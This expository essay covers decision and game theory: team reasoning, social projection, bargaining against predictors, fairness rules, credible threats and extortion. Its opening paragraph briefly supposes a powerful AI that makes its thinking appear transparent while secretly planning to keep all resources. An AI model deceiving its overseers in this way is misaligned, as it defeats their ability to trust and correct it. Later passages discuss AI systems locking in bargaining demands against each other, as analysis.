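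The prisoner would do better to pay if the jailer could recognise prisoners who pay and released only them. It would then have a reason to make its thinking easy to read. Unfortunately for the jailer, it would have an even stronger reason to make its thinking appear easy to read while planning to keep everything. (This argument comes from debates about AI, in which some people hope that a powerful system with a logical decision theory would leave humans a share of the universe's resources.)

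Third parties could give the agent another reason to be kind. Imagine a population in which some opponents are rocks with "cooperate" painted on them and the rest are judges, who cooperate only with agents that would cooperate with both judges and rocks. An agent that cooperates with everyone gets 2 from each opponent. An agent that exploits the rocks gets 3 from each rock and 1 from each judge. The cooperative agent therefore scores higher on average if more than half of the opponents are judges. People who think outsiders should expect no kindness doubt that such judges are common or that they control enough of what the agent wants. Decision theory can't settle that question, because it depends on what the population is like.

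The argument also assumes that the agent doesn't care about outsiders for their own sake. An agent that did care would still be generous to them, even if it used a logical decision theory.

### Team reasoning

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed an account of cooperation, called team reasoning, that doesn't rely on correlated choices or matching code. A player using team reasoning asks "what should we do?" rather than the usual "what should I do, given what the others are likely to do?" It finds the combination of acts that is best for the group, then does its own part.

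Their favourite example was Hi-Lo, a game in which two players get 2 each if both choose "high" and 1 each if both choose "low". Almost everyone thinks "high" is the obvious choice. But best-responding players face the same regress of expectations as in the stag hunt, and if each is certain the other will choose "low", both will choose "low", which is a Nash equilibrium. A team reasoner avoids the regress by comparing the pairs of choices directly and seeing that "high" for both is best.

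Choosing "high" in Hi-Lo is weak evidence that people reason as teams, because other theories also predict that choice. A player who thinks the other is choosing at random expects 1 from "high" and 0.5 from "low". A player who expects the other to match its choice will also prefer "high". Team reasoning makes more distinctive predictions when some players may not be taking part.

Bacharach also modelled the case in which each player reasons as a team member with probability w and otherwise acts as an individual, without knowing which the others are doing. Team members choose the plan that gives the group the highest average payoff, allowing for the chance that some players won't follow it.

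Take the stag hunt that pays 4 each for hunting stag together, 3 for hare and nothing for stag alone. Suppose that anyone who isn't a team member hunts hare. If team members hunt stag, there are three possible results:

- both players hunt stag, with probability w², and average 4;
- only one hunts stag, with probability 2w(1 − w), and they average 1.5;
- both hunt hare, with probability (1 − w)², and average 3.

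The expected average is 4w² − 3w + 3. Hunting hare gives 3 for certain, so the team should hunt stag only if w is above 3/4. An individual hunter has the same threshold, so in this game the "we" and "I" questions have the same answer, given the same estimate of what the partner will do.

The two questions have different answers in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If team members cooperate and everyone else defects, the average payoff is 1 + w, compared with 1 if everyone defects, so a team member should cooperate however small w is. When w is 0.1, a cooperating team member can expect only 0.2 for itself, while a selfish noncausal player would cooperate only if w were above 1/2. Bacharach's team member accepts this loss because the defector who benefits is part of the group whose average payoff the team member is trying to maximize. In Sugden's more cautious version, people have reason to act as team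 members only if they can be confident that the others will do so too.

How a team looks from outside depends on whom it includes in "we". In the six-player public-goods game, each unit contributed costs 1 and pays the players 2.4 in total, split equally. A team that counts everyone's payoff should contribute even if it has only one member, and an outsider would see that player as an altruist. A team that counts only its own members' payoffs should contribute only if it has at least three members. Bacharach thought that people switch between "I" and "we" depending on how they see their situation, so an outsider may have to predict how the players will frame the game as well as what they want.

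Bacharach's model takes the value of w as given. A player in a real game has to estimate how many others will cooperate, and psychologists have found that people often use themselves as a guide.

### Projection onto ingroups and outgroups

Social projection means using one's own choices or attitudes to predict other people's. Krueger (2008) holds that people project more onto those who are socially closer to them. Most people strongly expect members of their own groups to act as they do, but have no firm expectation about outsiders.

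Dhami and al-Nowaihi build this into game theory by giving each player a social projection function, which specifies what the player expects the others to do for each strategy it might choose itself. Another player belongs to its ingroup if that expectation changes with its own strategy, and to its outgroup if it doesn't. A causal reasoner puts everyone else in the outgroup. At the other extreme, a player with an identity projection function expects another player to do exactly what it does. The linked members in the public-goods game expect this of each other and have fixed beliefs about everyone else.

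These labels describe how a player forms beliefs and need not match the groups it thinks it belongs to. One player may put another in its ingroup without the other doing the same. *Evidential Equilibria* (2015), a later account of the theory, discusses a contrast effect, in which people competing with members of their own group expect those rivals to do the opposite of what they themselves do. Someone certain to do the opposite of what a player does counts as an ingroup member, because the player's own choice is informative about theirs.

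A game with projection functions is an evidential game. It is in evidential equilibrium if each player's strategy is best according to its own function, even if the resulting beliefs are false. For example, when Row cooperates because it mistakes a causal player for its copy, the outcome is an evidential equilibrium. An evidential equilibrium is consistent if every player is also right about what the others do. When all players are causal reasoners, the consistent evidential equilibria are the Nash equilibria.

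Players in an evidential game don't need to know each other's projection functions or share any beliefs, unlike the players in Spohn's dependency equilibrium. This makes the theory easier to apply to strangers, but its predictions then depend heavily on the functions the modeller chooses. For instance, if each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma expects the other to do the opposite of what they do, both defect, having wrongly expected the other to cooperate.

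Game theorists may object that experience would correct such mistakes. *Evidential Equilibria* answers that beliefs in one-off games are often wrong, and that many real decisions offer little chance to practise.

People can project in this way without accepting evidential decision theory. Experiments that Dhami and al-Nowaihi review suggest that people do it automatically and without noticing, even while busy with another mental task, and that stopping takes considerable effort. *Evidential Equilibria* treats projection as a useful rule of thumb rather than a valid inference, because an act that is better in every possible case must be better overall. Evidential decision theorists reject that principle when the act is evidence about which case is real.

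### What people expect of each other

Dhami and al-Nowaihi report that about 50% of people cooperate in one-round Prisoner's Dilemma experiments when the experimenters use neutral labels, and up to 60% when they describe the game as cooperative. On the British television show *Golden Balls*, 55% of contestants cooperated when the stakes were above £500 and 74% when they were lower. The show is an imperfect test because contestants talk to each other before choosing and choose in front of an audience. Defecting also does not always pay more, since a contestant whose opponent defects gets nothing either way.

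According to Dhami and al-Nowaihi, people who cooperate put the probability that the other player will cooperate at between 0.6 and 0.7, while people who defect put it at between 0.3 and 0.4. This gap fits evidential reasoning but is too small to explain cooperation by itself. If a typical player's expectation would change with her own choice by as much as these figures differ, the probability she gives to the other player cooperating would be at most 0.7 if she cooperates (p) and at least 0.3 if she defects (q). At those limits, with the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which Dhami and al-Nowaihi also use, cooperating would be worth 1.4 and defecting 1.6. *Evidential Equilibria* uses payoffs of 10, 8, 4 and 0, which favour cooperation more, but defecting would still be slightly better, at 5.8 against 5.6. Some individuals may see a much stronger link than these averages suggest, but the other cooperators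 must have some other reason to cooperate.

People also project their own choices onto others outside games. In 1977 Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to walk around a campus wearing a sandwich board that said "REPENT". Those who agreed estimated that 63.5% of their peers would also agree, while those who refused estimated that only 23.3% would.

Dhami and al-Nowaihi point out that these estimates can't both be right. That doesn't make either group irrational, because students had their own differing reactions as evidence. The gap between the groups' estimates is not much larger than the one-third gap that would arise if students started by considering every rate in the population equally likely.

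Projection is harder to defend when people have better evidence. American voters can read the same opinion polls, but in a survey before the 1952 presidential election, 81.4% of Democratic voters expected Adlai Stevenson to win and 85.9% of Republican voters expected Dwight Eisenhower to win. In 1984, however, only 28.8% of Democratic voters expected Walter Mondale to beat Ronald Reagan, so strong enough public evidence limits projection. Such surveys don't show that voters use their own choice to predict other people's, because some may believe what they would like to be true.

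Players' choices and expectations can be correlated for more than one reason. People may expect cooperation because they have decided to cooperate, in which case the expectation need not affect the decision. They may also cooperate because they already expected the other player to, and want to return the favour. *Perceptions of Self and Other in the Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that players who project their own attitudes onto others are more likely to cooperate, independently of concerns about reputation and self-image. It also reports that people see cooperators as more moral than defectors, but see a cooperator whose opponent defects as less competent. An outsider who watches a group member lose money to a defector may likewise conclude that the member is good but not very clever.

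### Changing the opponent

If people cooperate because they see their own choice as evidence of the other player's, they should cooperate less when the other player isn't like them. Acevedo and Krueger investigated this in *Evidential Reasoning in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2005). According to Dhami and al-Nowaihi, Acevedo and Krueger's evidence indicates that people use evidential reasoning about other humans but not about nonhuman opponents.

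Showing that people cooperate less with a machine would not establish this, since they may also care less about what a machine receives. An experimenter would need to show that players' expectations about the machine vary less with their own choices. Computers are also an awkward comparison because some people attribute human qualities to them, and if the program plays differently from a human, the experiment changes both the kind of opponent and how it plays.

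Gächter and Thöni (2005) kept the human opponents but changed how people were grouped. Subjects played one round of a public-goods game, and the experimenters then put the three highest contributors in one group, the next three in another, and so on. Over the next ten rounds, the top group contributed much more than the others and came close to the maximum in several rounds. Contributions fell sharply in the last round, but mostly in the bottom group.

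Dhami and al-Nowaihi read this as support for evidential reasoning, because people who know they are among like-minded players have more reason to expect others to match their contribution. But people who had already contributed the most would probably contribute more than average in any group. Many people also like to match what others give, and a causal player with that preference would contribute a lot in a generous group. Repeated rounds give even selfish causal players a reason to contribute early, if they think it will encourage the others. The results show that sorting people helps cooperation, but not which of these explanations is right.

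Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992) ran an experiment that better distinguishes between the explanations. Students played a series of one-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against different opponents, and in some rounds they learned the opponent's choice before making their own. They cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the opponent had defected, 16% when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know the opponent's choice.

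Simple social preferences can't explain this pattern. A player who likes to return favours should cooperate most when certain that the opponent has cooperated, and one who cares about the opponent's payoff has no special reason to cooperate more under uncertainty. If a player's choice depended only on what the opponent had done, the cooperation rate under uncertainty should lie between 3% and 16%. Even if no player cooperated in both known cases, players who cooperated in either one could account for cooperation in at most 19% of the choices under uncertainty. At least another 18% came from players who cooperated only when they didn't know what the opponent had done.

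Evidential reasoning predicts a difference between players who know their opponent's move and players who don't. A player who doesn't know it may treat its own cooperation as a sign that the opponent will cooperate too. Once the player knows the move, its own choice is no further evidence about the opponent, so defecting is better.

Shafir and Tversky suggested a similar idea, quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if they could influence the opponent's choice, although they don't really believe that they can. *Social projection and a quantum approach for behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Busemeyer and Pothos, connects social projection with a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory. In such models, the probability of cooperating when the opponent's choice is unknown doesn't have to lie between the probabilities when the opponent is known to cooperate and known to defect.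 The model can fit the data without assuming that players have any view on whether evidence is a reason to act.

Confusion is another possible explanation. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a computer and told them its strategy, Grim, which is to cooperate until the opponent defects once and then defect for the rest of the game. With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a selfish player should cooperate throughout if the chance of another round is always above 1/2, and defect from the start if it is below. Evidential and causal players would agree about this, because the computer's later moves are effects of what the player does. The player also has no other person to care about and no uncertainty about how the opponent decides.

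Even so, only 1–3% of the subjects behaved exactly as the theory of rational choice predicts, and only 3–8% did so at least 95% of the time. *Evidential Equilibria* gives little weight to mistakes, arguing that one-round games are very simple. A repeated game is harder, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they make it harder to attribute every unexpected choice to a different decision procedure. An outsider who sees someone cooperate in a one-round game may be watching an altruist, a team member, a person who projects or someone who has misunderstood the rules.

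## Why can a player who ignores the other's reasoning win the larger share?

Knowing more about an opponent usually helps a player, but in some bargaining games it can lower the player's payoff. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe one such game in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* and credit it to Vladimir Slepnev. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both receive nothing.

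Every pair of demands that adds up to $10 is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who asked for more would get nothing and one who asked for less would get less. As in Chicken, the payoffs don't show which equilibrium to expect. Two equally capable players would presumably settle on $5 each.

Suppose that a human plays against a program that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) and can simulate her completely. She knows little about UDT except that the program is very good at prediction. She expects it to predict whatever she writes, so she writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1, since any larger number would get it nothing. Soares and Fallenstein describe her advantage as an "epistemic high ground", or as something like moving first. They find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent.

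They also describe an idealised version of UDT that shows how the program arrives at 1. It goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst, looking for a proof that one of its choices would lead to that payoff, and makes the first choice for which it finds a proof. Since the program can prove that the human writes 9, it finds no choice that yields more than $1.

The human still relies on one fact about her opponent, that it forecasts correctly and then chooses a best response. If she is wrong about that, she may get nothing. Suppose she thinks she faces such an opponent with probability c, and otherwise one who always writes 5. Writing 9 gets her $9c on average, while writing 5 gets her $5 in either case, so she should write 9 only if c is above 5/9.

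### When an agent can simulate its predictor

A variant of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor" has the same structure. The agent has far more computing power than the predictor and can simulate it, so it knows before choosing whether the closed box holds the million. Either way, it gets a thousand more by taking both boxes. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can work out by general reasoning that such an agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A slower agent that the predictor expected to take only the closed box would get the million.

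In both problems, the weaker party knows that the stronger one will work out its move and choose a best response to it. The stronger party treats that move as fixed, although the weaker party chose it because of how the stronger one reasons. The stronger party loses in both cases, although the human profits from this and the predictor does not.

Existing versions of updateless decision theory (UDT) don't prevent such losses, because they still update on facts that the agent calculates, including the result of a simulation. A "logically updateless" agent would ignore those results too when choosing its policy, but nobody has found a way to design one without causing other problems. Telling the agent not to run the simulation would solve this case, but a general theory would have to include an account of when an agent should stop thinking, and the formal versions of UDT have no such concept.

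One objection to the Newcomb variant is that a predictor so much weaker than the agent may not be reliable, because the agent could simulate it and do the opposite of what it predicted. The agent also needs some reason to believe the predictor is accurate. If it learned this from dealing with many earlier predictors, it would also have learned that agents who leave the thousand find the million, and it could act on that.

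In the demand game, even a player who managed to ignore its own forecast could not count on half the money. DiGiovanni (2023) points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that two updateless players who both refuse to consider each other's demands are again playing a simultaneous game of Chicken. Each has reason to demand a lot if it expects the other to give way, and the two may start with different expectations.

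### Is the weak player just a rock?

Some critics see no puzzle here. They say the problem stipulates that the weak player is a rock with "$9" painted on it. Nobody can get more than $1 from such a rock, so on their view the program that writes 1 has made no mistake.

Those who take the puzzle seriously reply that the weak player, the human, is reasoning about her opponent. She demands $9 because she expects the program to update on her decision, whereas a rock with "9" written on it would make the same demand of anyone. If she knew that the program would write 5 whatever it foresaw, she would write 5 too, so the program's way of deciding costs it $4.

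The critics can accept this and still deny that the program has chosen badly. The human writes 5 when facing a program that always writes 5, but 9 when facing one that chooses best responses. Comparing the programs' winnings therefore means comparing two different problems, while an agent has to decide what to do in the problem it faces. Under UDT's current definition, the human's demand does not depend on the program's decision. But that definition is part of what is in dispute, so UDT's supporters can't use it to settle the matter.

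It is also unclear which players count as agents. Soares and Fallenstein ask how complex a decision procedure must be to count as one, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it does.

### Losing to some opponents is unavoidable

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, argued in the discussion of Wei Dai's 2023 post that no decision theory can do best against every opponent. Her example is a game of Chicken against a rock that goes straight, in which a driver following any sane theory swerves. Suppose a driver gets 5 by going straight while the other swerves, −1 by swerving alone, 0 if both swerve and −100 in a crash.

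Suppose some ideal theory gives a unique answer in every game. Two drivers who both use it are in identical positions, so they must do equally well on average. The best they can do is toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each an average of 2. The rock gets 5 against a driver who uses the ideal theory, which is more than two such drivers can average against each other.

Dai replied that a rock is not a decision theory, so this is a different puzzle from the success of causal agents in his mixed population. Rocks also do badly against each other. If a fraction r of the drivers are rocks, and the rest use the ideal theory and recognise rocks, a rock averages 5 − 105r and an ideal driver averages 2 − 3r, so rocks do better only if fewer than one driver in 34 is a rock.

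Rocks are harder to keep out of the demand game, where a clash does much less harm. Suppose that some players are rocks who always demand $9, while the others give way to them and split the money equally among themselves. The rocks do better than the others until they make up 80% of the population. At that point everyone averages $1.80, compared with $5 if nobody demanded $9. Giving way is the best response to any single rock, but players who always give way to rocks make it profitable to act like one.

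### Giving way with a certain probability

In a work of fiction, Yudkowsky proposed a way to avoid rewarding large demands without refusing them all. The player accepts an unfair demand with a probability that gives the demander slightly less, on average, than a fair demand would. If $5 is the fair share and the opponent demands $6, the player accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so the opponent averages just under $5. In the demand game, the player can refuse by writing 5, which takes the total above 10.

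| Opponent's demand | Probability of giving way | Opponent's average | Player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 | $5 | $5 |
| $6 | just under 5/6 | just under $5 | about $3.33 |
| $7 | just under 5/7 | just under $5 | about $2.14 |
| $8 | just under 5/8 | just under $5 | about $1.25 |
| $9 | just under 5/9 | just under $5 | about $0.56 |

The probabilities must be slightly below these fractions, because otherwise the opponent would have no reason to prefer the fair demand. Yudkowsky makes the shortfall larger for larger demands, so an opponent does worse the more it demands. A player who refused every demand above $5 would also discourage unfair demands, but would get nothing whenever someone made one.

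The same method works in other games. Let f be the opponent's fair share, v what it gets if the player gives way, and w what it gets if the player refuses. The player should give way with a probability just below

(f − w) / (v − w).

In the game of Chicken above, the fair share is 2, the average each driver gets by tossing a coin. Against a driver who insists on going straight, v is 5 and w is −100, so the player gives way with a probability just below 102/105, or about 97%. The insisting driver then averages slightly less than 2. They crash about 3% of the time, whereas they would crash every time if the player never gave way.

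The calculation assumes that a refusal is final. If an opponent can demand $9 first and then ask for $5 when the player refuses, the opponent averages about $7.20 and the player about $2.80. The player could refuse any second offer, but the opponent may have a good reason to make one, such as discovering that its alternatives are worse than it thought. The player can't always tell such a reason from a bargaining trick.

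### What the rule costs against a real rock

A rock will not lower its demand, however the player responds. A player who gives way five times in nine to a rock that demands $9 gets $0.56 on average, while one who always gives way gets $1. In the Chicken example, occasional crashes lower the average from −1 to about −3.8.

Whether this loss is worth accepting depends on how common rocks are. Suppose that every opponent is either a rock that demands $9 or a reasoner who knows the player's rule and responds to it. If the player always gives way, the reasoners also demand $9, and the player gets $1 from everyone. If the player uses Yudkowsky's rule, the reasoners ask for $5 and the rocks still demand $9. The rule is better than always giving way unless more than 90% of opponents are rocks. In Chicken, the threshold is about 51%. The rule would be less worthwhile if some opponents did not know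 about it or did not believe it.

A player could avoid the loss by making an exception for rocks, just as everyone swerves for a boulder rolling down a hill. But this exception gives other players a reason to look like rocks. One way to do so is to send a representative with no authority to change the terms, as companies do when they give a complaint to an employee who can't offer a refund. Supporters of the rule answer that a player should swerve for a boulder that fell by chance but apply the rule if someone put it there to make drivers swerve. To do that, the player has to know how the boulder got there.

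### When players disagree about what is fair

So far both players have agreed that $5 is the fair share. Now suppose Rowena sincerely believes she should get $6, while Colin believes they should get $5 each. If Rowena makes the demand, Colin gives way with a probability just under 5/6, so she averages about $5 and he averages about $3.33. If Colin makes the demand, he asks for $5. Rowena thinks he deserves only $4, so she gives way with a probability just under 4/5, and each averages about $4. Their disagreement over $1 loses them about $1.67 of the $10 when Rowena makes the demand and about $2 when Colin does. If each thinks they deserve $8, whoever makes the demand averages only about $2 and the other gets about $0.50.

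An earlier proposal by Yudkowsky did not use chance. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013), he suggests accepting an unfair bargain only if the other player also does worse than it would in a fair one. His example is four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which steady cooperation gives each player a total of 12 and steady defection gives each 8. Say that Rowena considers 12 each to be fair, while Colin thinks that she should get 11 and he should get 13. If she accepted his terms, she would reward him for his view of fairness. But she can accept 10 for herself and 11 for him, since he would have got 12 on her terms. He can accept this too, because she would have got 11 on his terms, and both of them do better than they would by defecting throughout. (*Cooperative Oracles* generalises the idea by giving each player a "fair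 set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.)

Stuart Armstrong suggested that each player should get what the other considers that player's fair share. Rowena would then get 11 and Colin 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. Neither could gain by claiming more, because each player's claim affects only what the other gets. The same feature is a weakness, because Rowena could decide that Colin deserves only 9, which would lower his payoff and leave hers at 11. A player with even slight ill will could therefore harm the other, or threaten to, without losing anything. Yudkowsky's version prevents this by lowering both players' payoffs when they disagree, and a small penalty may be enough.

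All these methods assume that each player already has a standard of fairness. An equal split is an obvious standard for money, but Yudkowsky notes that utilities have no common scale on which to divide them equally. Reasonable people can disagree even about money. Suppose Rowena and Colin can divide $10 if they agree on how to split it. If they don't agree, she gets $4 elsewhere and he gets nothing. She proposes that they share the $6 gained by agreeing equally, which gives her $7 and him $3. He thinks they should split the whole $10 equally. By the formula above, he accepts her demand with a probability just under (5 − 4)/(7 − 4), or 1/3. She then averages just under $5 and he averages just under $1, although he would have got $3 by her standard and $5 by his own.

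### DiGiovanni's objection

A player following what DiGiovanni calls the "Fair Policy" commits to a fair demand and rejects unfair demands in proportion to how unfair they are. DiGiovanni argues that even if everyone who wants a fair division agrees on what it is, the policy prevents harmful clashes only if one of two assumptions holds, and he finds neither plausible.

One assumption is that nearly all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining will adopt the policy. If they have to commit before they can communicate, each would need to reason in nearly the same way and regard its own choice as determining the others'. Two agents can accept the same decision theory and still lack this link, because they may model the situation differently, notice different evidence or use different approximations. Agents also won't necessarily converge on the most effective way to bargain. How well a method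 works depends on the opponents it meets, so agents with different histories or expectations may have good reason to prefer different methods. Some may also have to bargain before they are very good at it.

The alternative assumption is that an opponent will choose a best response to the Fair Policy. DiGiovanni asks why it should, when the player who adopts the policy refuses to best-respond to the opponent's policy. For similar reasons, the opponent may demand $9 and ignore whatever the player has committed to, hoping that enough players give way. The human does this to the program in the demand game.

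The objection doesn't apply to every argument for fair demands. A commenter on DiGiovanni's post argued that agents can avoid excessive demands without thinking alike. One agent might read another's code and see that the other will reject such demands, or conclude from experience that most agents accept only roughly fair terms. DiGiovanni agreed that both possibilities are important. But reading code can also reward excessive demands, because an agent that sees an opponent's fixed demand for $9 has the same reason to give way. Experience might also lead an agent to expect that some opponents have committed to high demands, which makes it risky to insist on fairness with everyone.

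A stronger reply is that fair demands are safer than unfair ones. Someone who demands $5 can reach a deal with everyone who asks for $5 or less, while someone who demands $9 needs an opponent willing to take $1. DiGiovanni accepts that high demands are generally riskier and doesn't expect them to be the norm. But an agent may still make one if it cares little about the damage from a clash or is confident that its opponent will give way. The reply makes it likely that fair demands will be common, but the Fair Policy needs more than that if a single clash could be disastrous.

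Repeated practice could also bring standards of fairness closer together. In Yudkowsky's story, children play a similar game for sweets and reject fewer offers as they learn what the others consider fair. But if a player changes its standard whenever others reject its offers, an opponent can exploit that player by rejecting fair offers. This danger is smaller among friends than among strangers, who may not get to practise anyway.

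Players can also try to make a clash less harmful. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) study changes to players' strategies that leave everyone better off whatever those strategies originally were. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) recommends this approach for preventing conflict between AI systems. He considers it unusually robust because it does not require the parties to agree on what is fair and does not shift bargaining power between them. He adds that they may still fail to adopt it, for example if two AIs each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before seeing that the other has done the same.

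Suppose two players will each demand either $6 or $4, and they agree that if both demand $6, each will take $2 instead of nothing. If their demands stay the same, neither can lose by this agreement. But it also makes demanding $6 less risky. A player should demand $6 only if the probability that the other will demand $4 is above 2/3 without the agreement, or above 1/2 with it.

DiGiovanni raised this problem in 2023 about Yudkowsky's proposal for settling on a bargain that both sides consider imperfect. An AI that is confident its opponent will back down may refuse to take part, because the opponent would demand more if it knew that disagreement would be less harmful. The opponent could promise to demand no more than it would have without the arrangement, but the AI would then have to verify what that demand would have been.

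## When does it pay to threaten, or to refuse, a player who decides differently?

The human in the demand game is done once she has written down 9, but a player who makes a threat may have to act again. If the other player refuses, carrying out the threat would hurt both of them, and by then the threatener may have no reason to do it.

In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) study a small game with this problem. Rowena can share, which gives her $7 and Colin $13, or grab. If she grabs, Colin can accept, which leaves her with $17 and him with $3, or punish her, which leaves both with nothing.

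Punishing costs Colin $3 and gains him nothing. If he is a causal player who cares only about money, he will therefore accept, and Rowena, who can foresee this, will grab. Colin may announce beforehand that he will punish her, but the announcement doesn't change his payoffs, and he would want her to believe it even if it were false. Game theorists say his threat is not credible. The game also has a Nash equilibrium in which Rowena shares because she expects punishment, but that equilibrium relies on a choice Colin would not want to make once she had grabbed.

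Colin's threat can deter Rowena even if she isn't certain that he will punish her. If r is the probability that he will, grabbing is worth 17(1 − r) to her, which is less than 7 when r is above 10/17, or about 59%. Colin has to raise r above this level, and he has several ways to do it.

### What makes a threat credible

Colin could commit himself, for example by setting up a machine that punishes any grab automatically. If Rowena sees the machine before she chooses, she shares, and he gets $13 instead of $3. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions two other ways to make a commitment credible. A threatener can carry out part of a threat to show that the rest is serious, though not if the threat concerns the distant future. A player can also announce a policy in public, so that backing down would damage its reputation. Targets can do this too, as the United States does by declaring that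 it never gives in to ransom demands from terrorists.

Colin may not need a machine if he follows functional decision theory (FDT). If Rowena can predict his policy, he gets $13 with a policy of punishing and $3 with one of accepting. He therefore adopts the policy of punishing, and would carry it out if she grabbed. But Rowena has to know this. If she mistakes him for a causal player, she grabs and both get nothing.

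Anger can also make a threat credible. In Dufwenberg and colleagues' model, a player's frustration is the gap between the payoff it expected and the best payoff it can still get. A frustrated player wants to hurt the other player, so Colin's utility is

(his money) − θ × (his frustration) × (Rowena's money),

where θ measures how prone he is to anger. If he expected Rowena to share, he expected $13 and can now get at most $3, so his frustration is 10. Accepting is then worth 3 − 170θ to him and punishing is worth 0, so he punishes if θ is above about 0.018. If he expected her to grab, he feels no frustration and accepts, however large θ is.

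In this model, a threat can become credible because people believe it. If Rowena believes Colin's threat, and he believes that she does, he expects her to share. A grab would then make him angry enough to punish her. Dufwenberg and colleagues tested this by letting some people in Colin's position, but not others, send a free-form message. They report that threats changed what both sides expected, made costly punishment more frequent and deterred grabbing. People who dislike going back on their word might also punish more often after making a threat, so the change in expectations is better evidence for the theory than the punishments alone.

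Scholars disagree about whether nuclear deterrence needs emotions of this kind. Field suggests that deterrence works because people are human and not entirely rational. *Explaining the Long Peace* replies that at least one consistent game-theoretic account of the Cold War reconciles mutual deterrence with rationality.

Doubt about what kind of player Colin is can have the same effect as anger. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a small doubt can be enough if a player faces a series of opponents. Suppose Colin plays against two people in turn, and the second sees what happened to the first. Both think he has probability m of being an obstinate type who always punishes. The second person shares only if she thinks this probability is at least 10/17.

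An ordinary Colin loses $3 if he punishes the first person for grabbing, but gains $10 if this persuades the second to share. If ordinary Colins always punished the first person, the second would learn nothing from a punishment and would grab. In equilibrium, they punish just often enough that a punishment raises the second person's probability that Colin is obstinate to exactly 10/17. If that probability is m at the start, the first person faces a probability of punishment of m divided by 10/17, or 1.7m. She shares if this is above 10/17, so m must be above (10/17)², or about 35%. Each further opponent multiplies the threshold by 10/17 again. With ten opponents left, the first of them shares if she thinks there is even a 0.5% chance that Colin is obstinate.

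In a later bargaining model by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul, either side may be obstinate. Ordinary bargainers imitate the obstinate ones and wait for the other side to give way, and the delay wastes part of what they are bargaining over.

These models assume that the players share an estimate of how common obstinate types are and know how ordinary types reason. If Colin thinks Rowena sees a 2% chance that he is obstinate, but she considers it impossible, he may punish her to protect a reputation he doesn't have.

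### How many targets have to refuse?

*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* gives an example of extortion. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has but costs her $500. She threatens to press the button unless he pays her $1,000.

Suppose Alice has committed herself to pressing the button if Bob refuses. Let g be her gain if he complies, c the cost to her of carrying out the threat, and h the probability that he complies. The threat is worth hg − (1 − h)c to her on average, so making it pays if

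h > c/(g + c).

In hundreds of dollars, g is 10 and c is 5, so Alice gains on average if h is above 1/3.

Bob also has a threshold. If q is the probability that Alice will press the button, refusing costs him $10,000q on average and paying costs him $1,000, so a causal Bob pays if q is above 1/10. If she demanded $9,000, he would pay only if q were above 9/10. Paying may also invite more threats. If Bob expects two further demands of $1,000 after paying the first, paying costs him $3,000 in total, and he should refuse unless q is above 3/10.

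The *Heuristics* page suggests that extortion works well only if the threatener can gain more than it can lose, paying costs the target less than the further harm from refusing, and the threat hurts the target more than the threatener. These are useful rules of thumb, but a committed threatener can profit even if one fails. If Alice's button also destroyed all of her own money, threatening would still pay as long as more than ten elevenths of her targets complied.

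If some people always refuse, everyone else pays, and Alice cannot tell them apart, she profits as long as fewer than two thirds of her targets are refusers. If 30% are refusers, each threat gains her $550 on average. Refusers receive the same threats as everyone else but lose $10,000, while someone who pays loses $1,000. If 70% are refusers, Alice would lose $50 per threat on average, so she stops making threats, which benefits both the refusers and the people who would have paid. Refusal is therefore a public good, but below the two-thirds threshold refusers lose more than they would by paying.

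This matters to a noncausal target whose choice is linked to other people's. Suppose half of all targets already refuse, and a linked group making up another fifth will all make the same choice. If the group refuses, 70% of targets refuse, the threats stop, and each member loses nothing instead of $1,000. If only 40% already refuse, the group's refusal would raise the total to only 60%. Alice would still threaten them, so they should pay.

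The threshold doesn't matter if Alice can recognise refusers. Suppose her predictions of whether a target will pay are right with probability a, and she threatens only those she expects to pay. A refuser then loses 10,000(1 − a) on average and a payer loses 1,000a, so refusing is better if a is above 10/11. Refusers therefore have a reason to make themselves easy to recognise, and payers have a reason to imitate them.

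Bob can also make a counterthreat using a button that, in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, her cost c rises from $500 to $2,500, and she needs more than five sevenths of her targets to pay. Refusers can then deter her once they exceed two sevenths of the population. But the counterthreat has the same weakness as Colin's threat to punish, because a causal Bob who had just lost everything would gain nothing by pressing his button.

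### Refusing a blackmailer who has already written

FDT offers the clearest reason to refuse when the threatener can predict the target. In an example from Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, a person has committed an indiscretion that would ruin them if exposed, and a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 to keep quiet. The blackmailer predicts people's reactions extremely well but not perfectly. The victim is certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing would not help deter future threats.

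Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. On his reading, an FDT agent refuses because people who refuse are less likely to receive such letters. He replies that this is irrelevant, because the letter has arrived and the agent can no longer avoid it.

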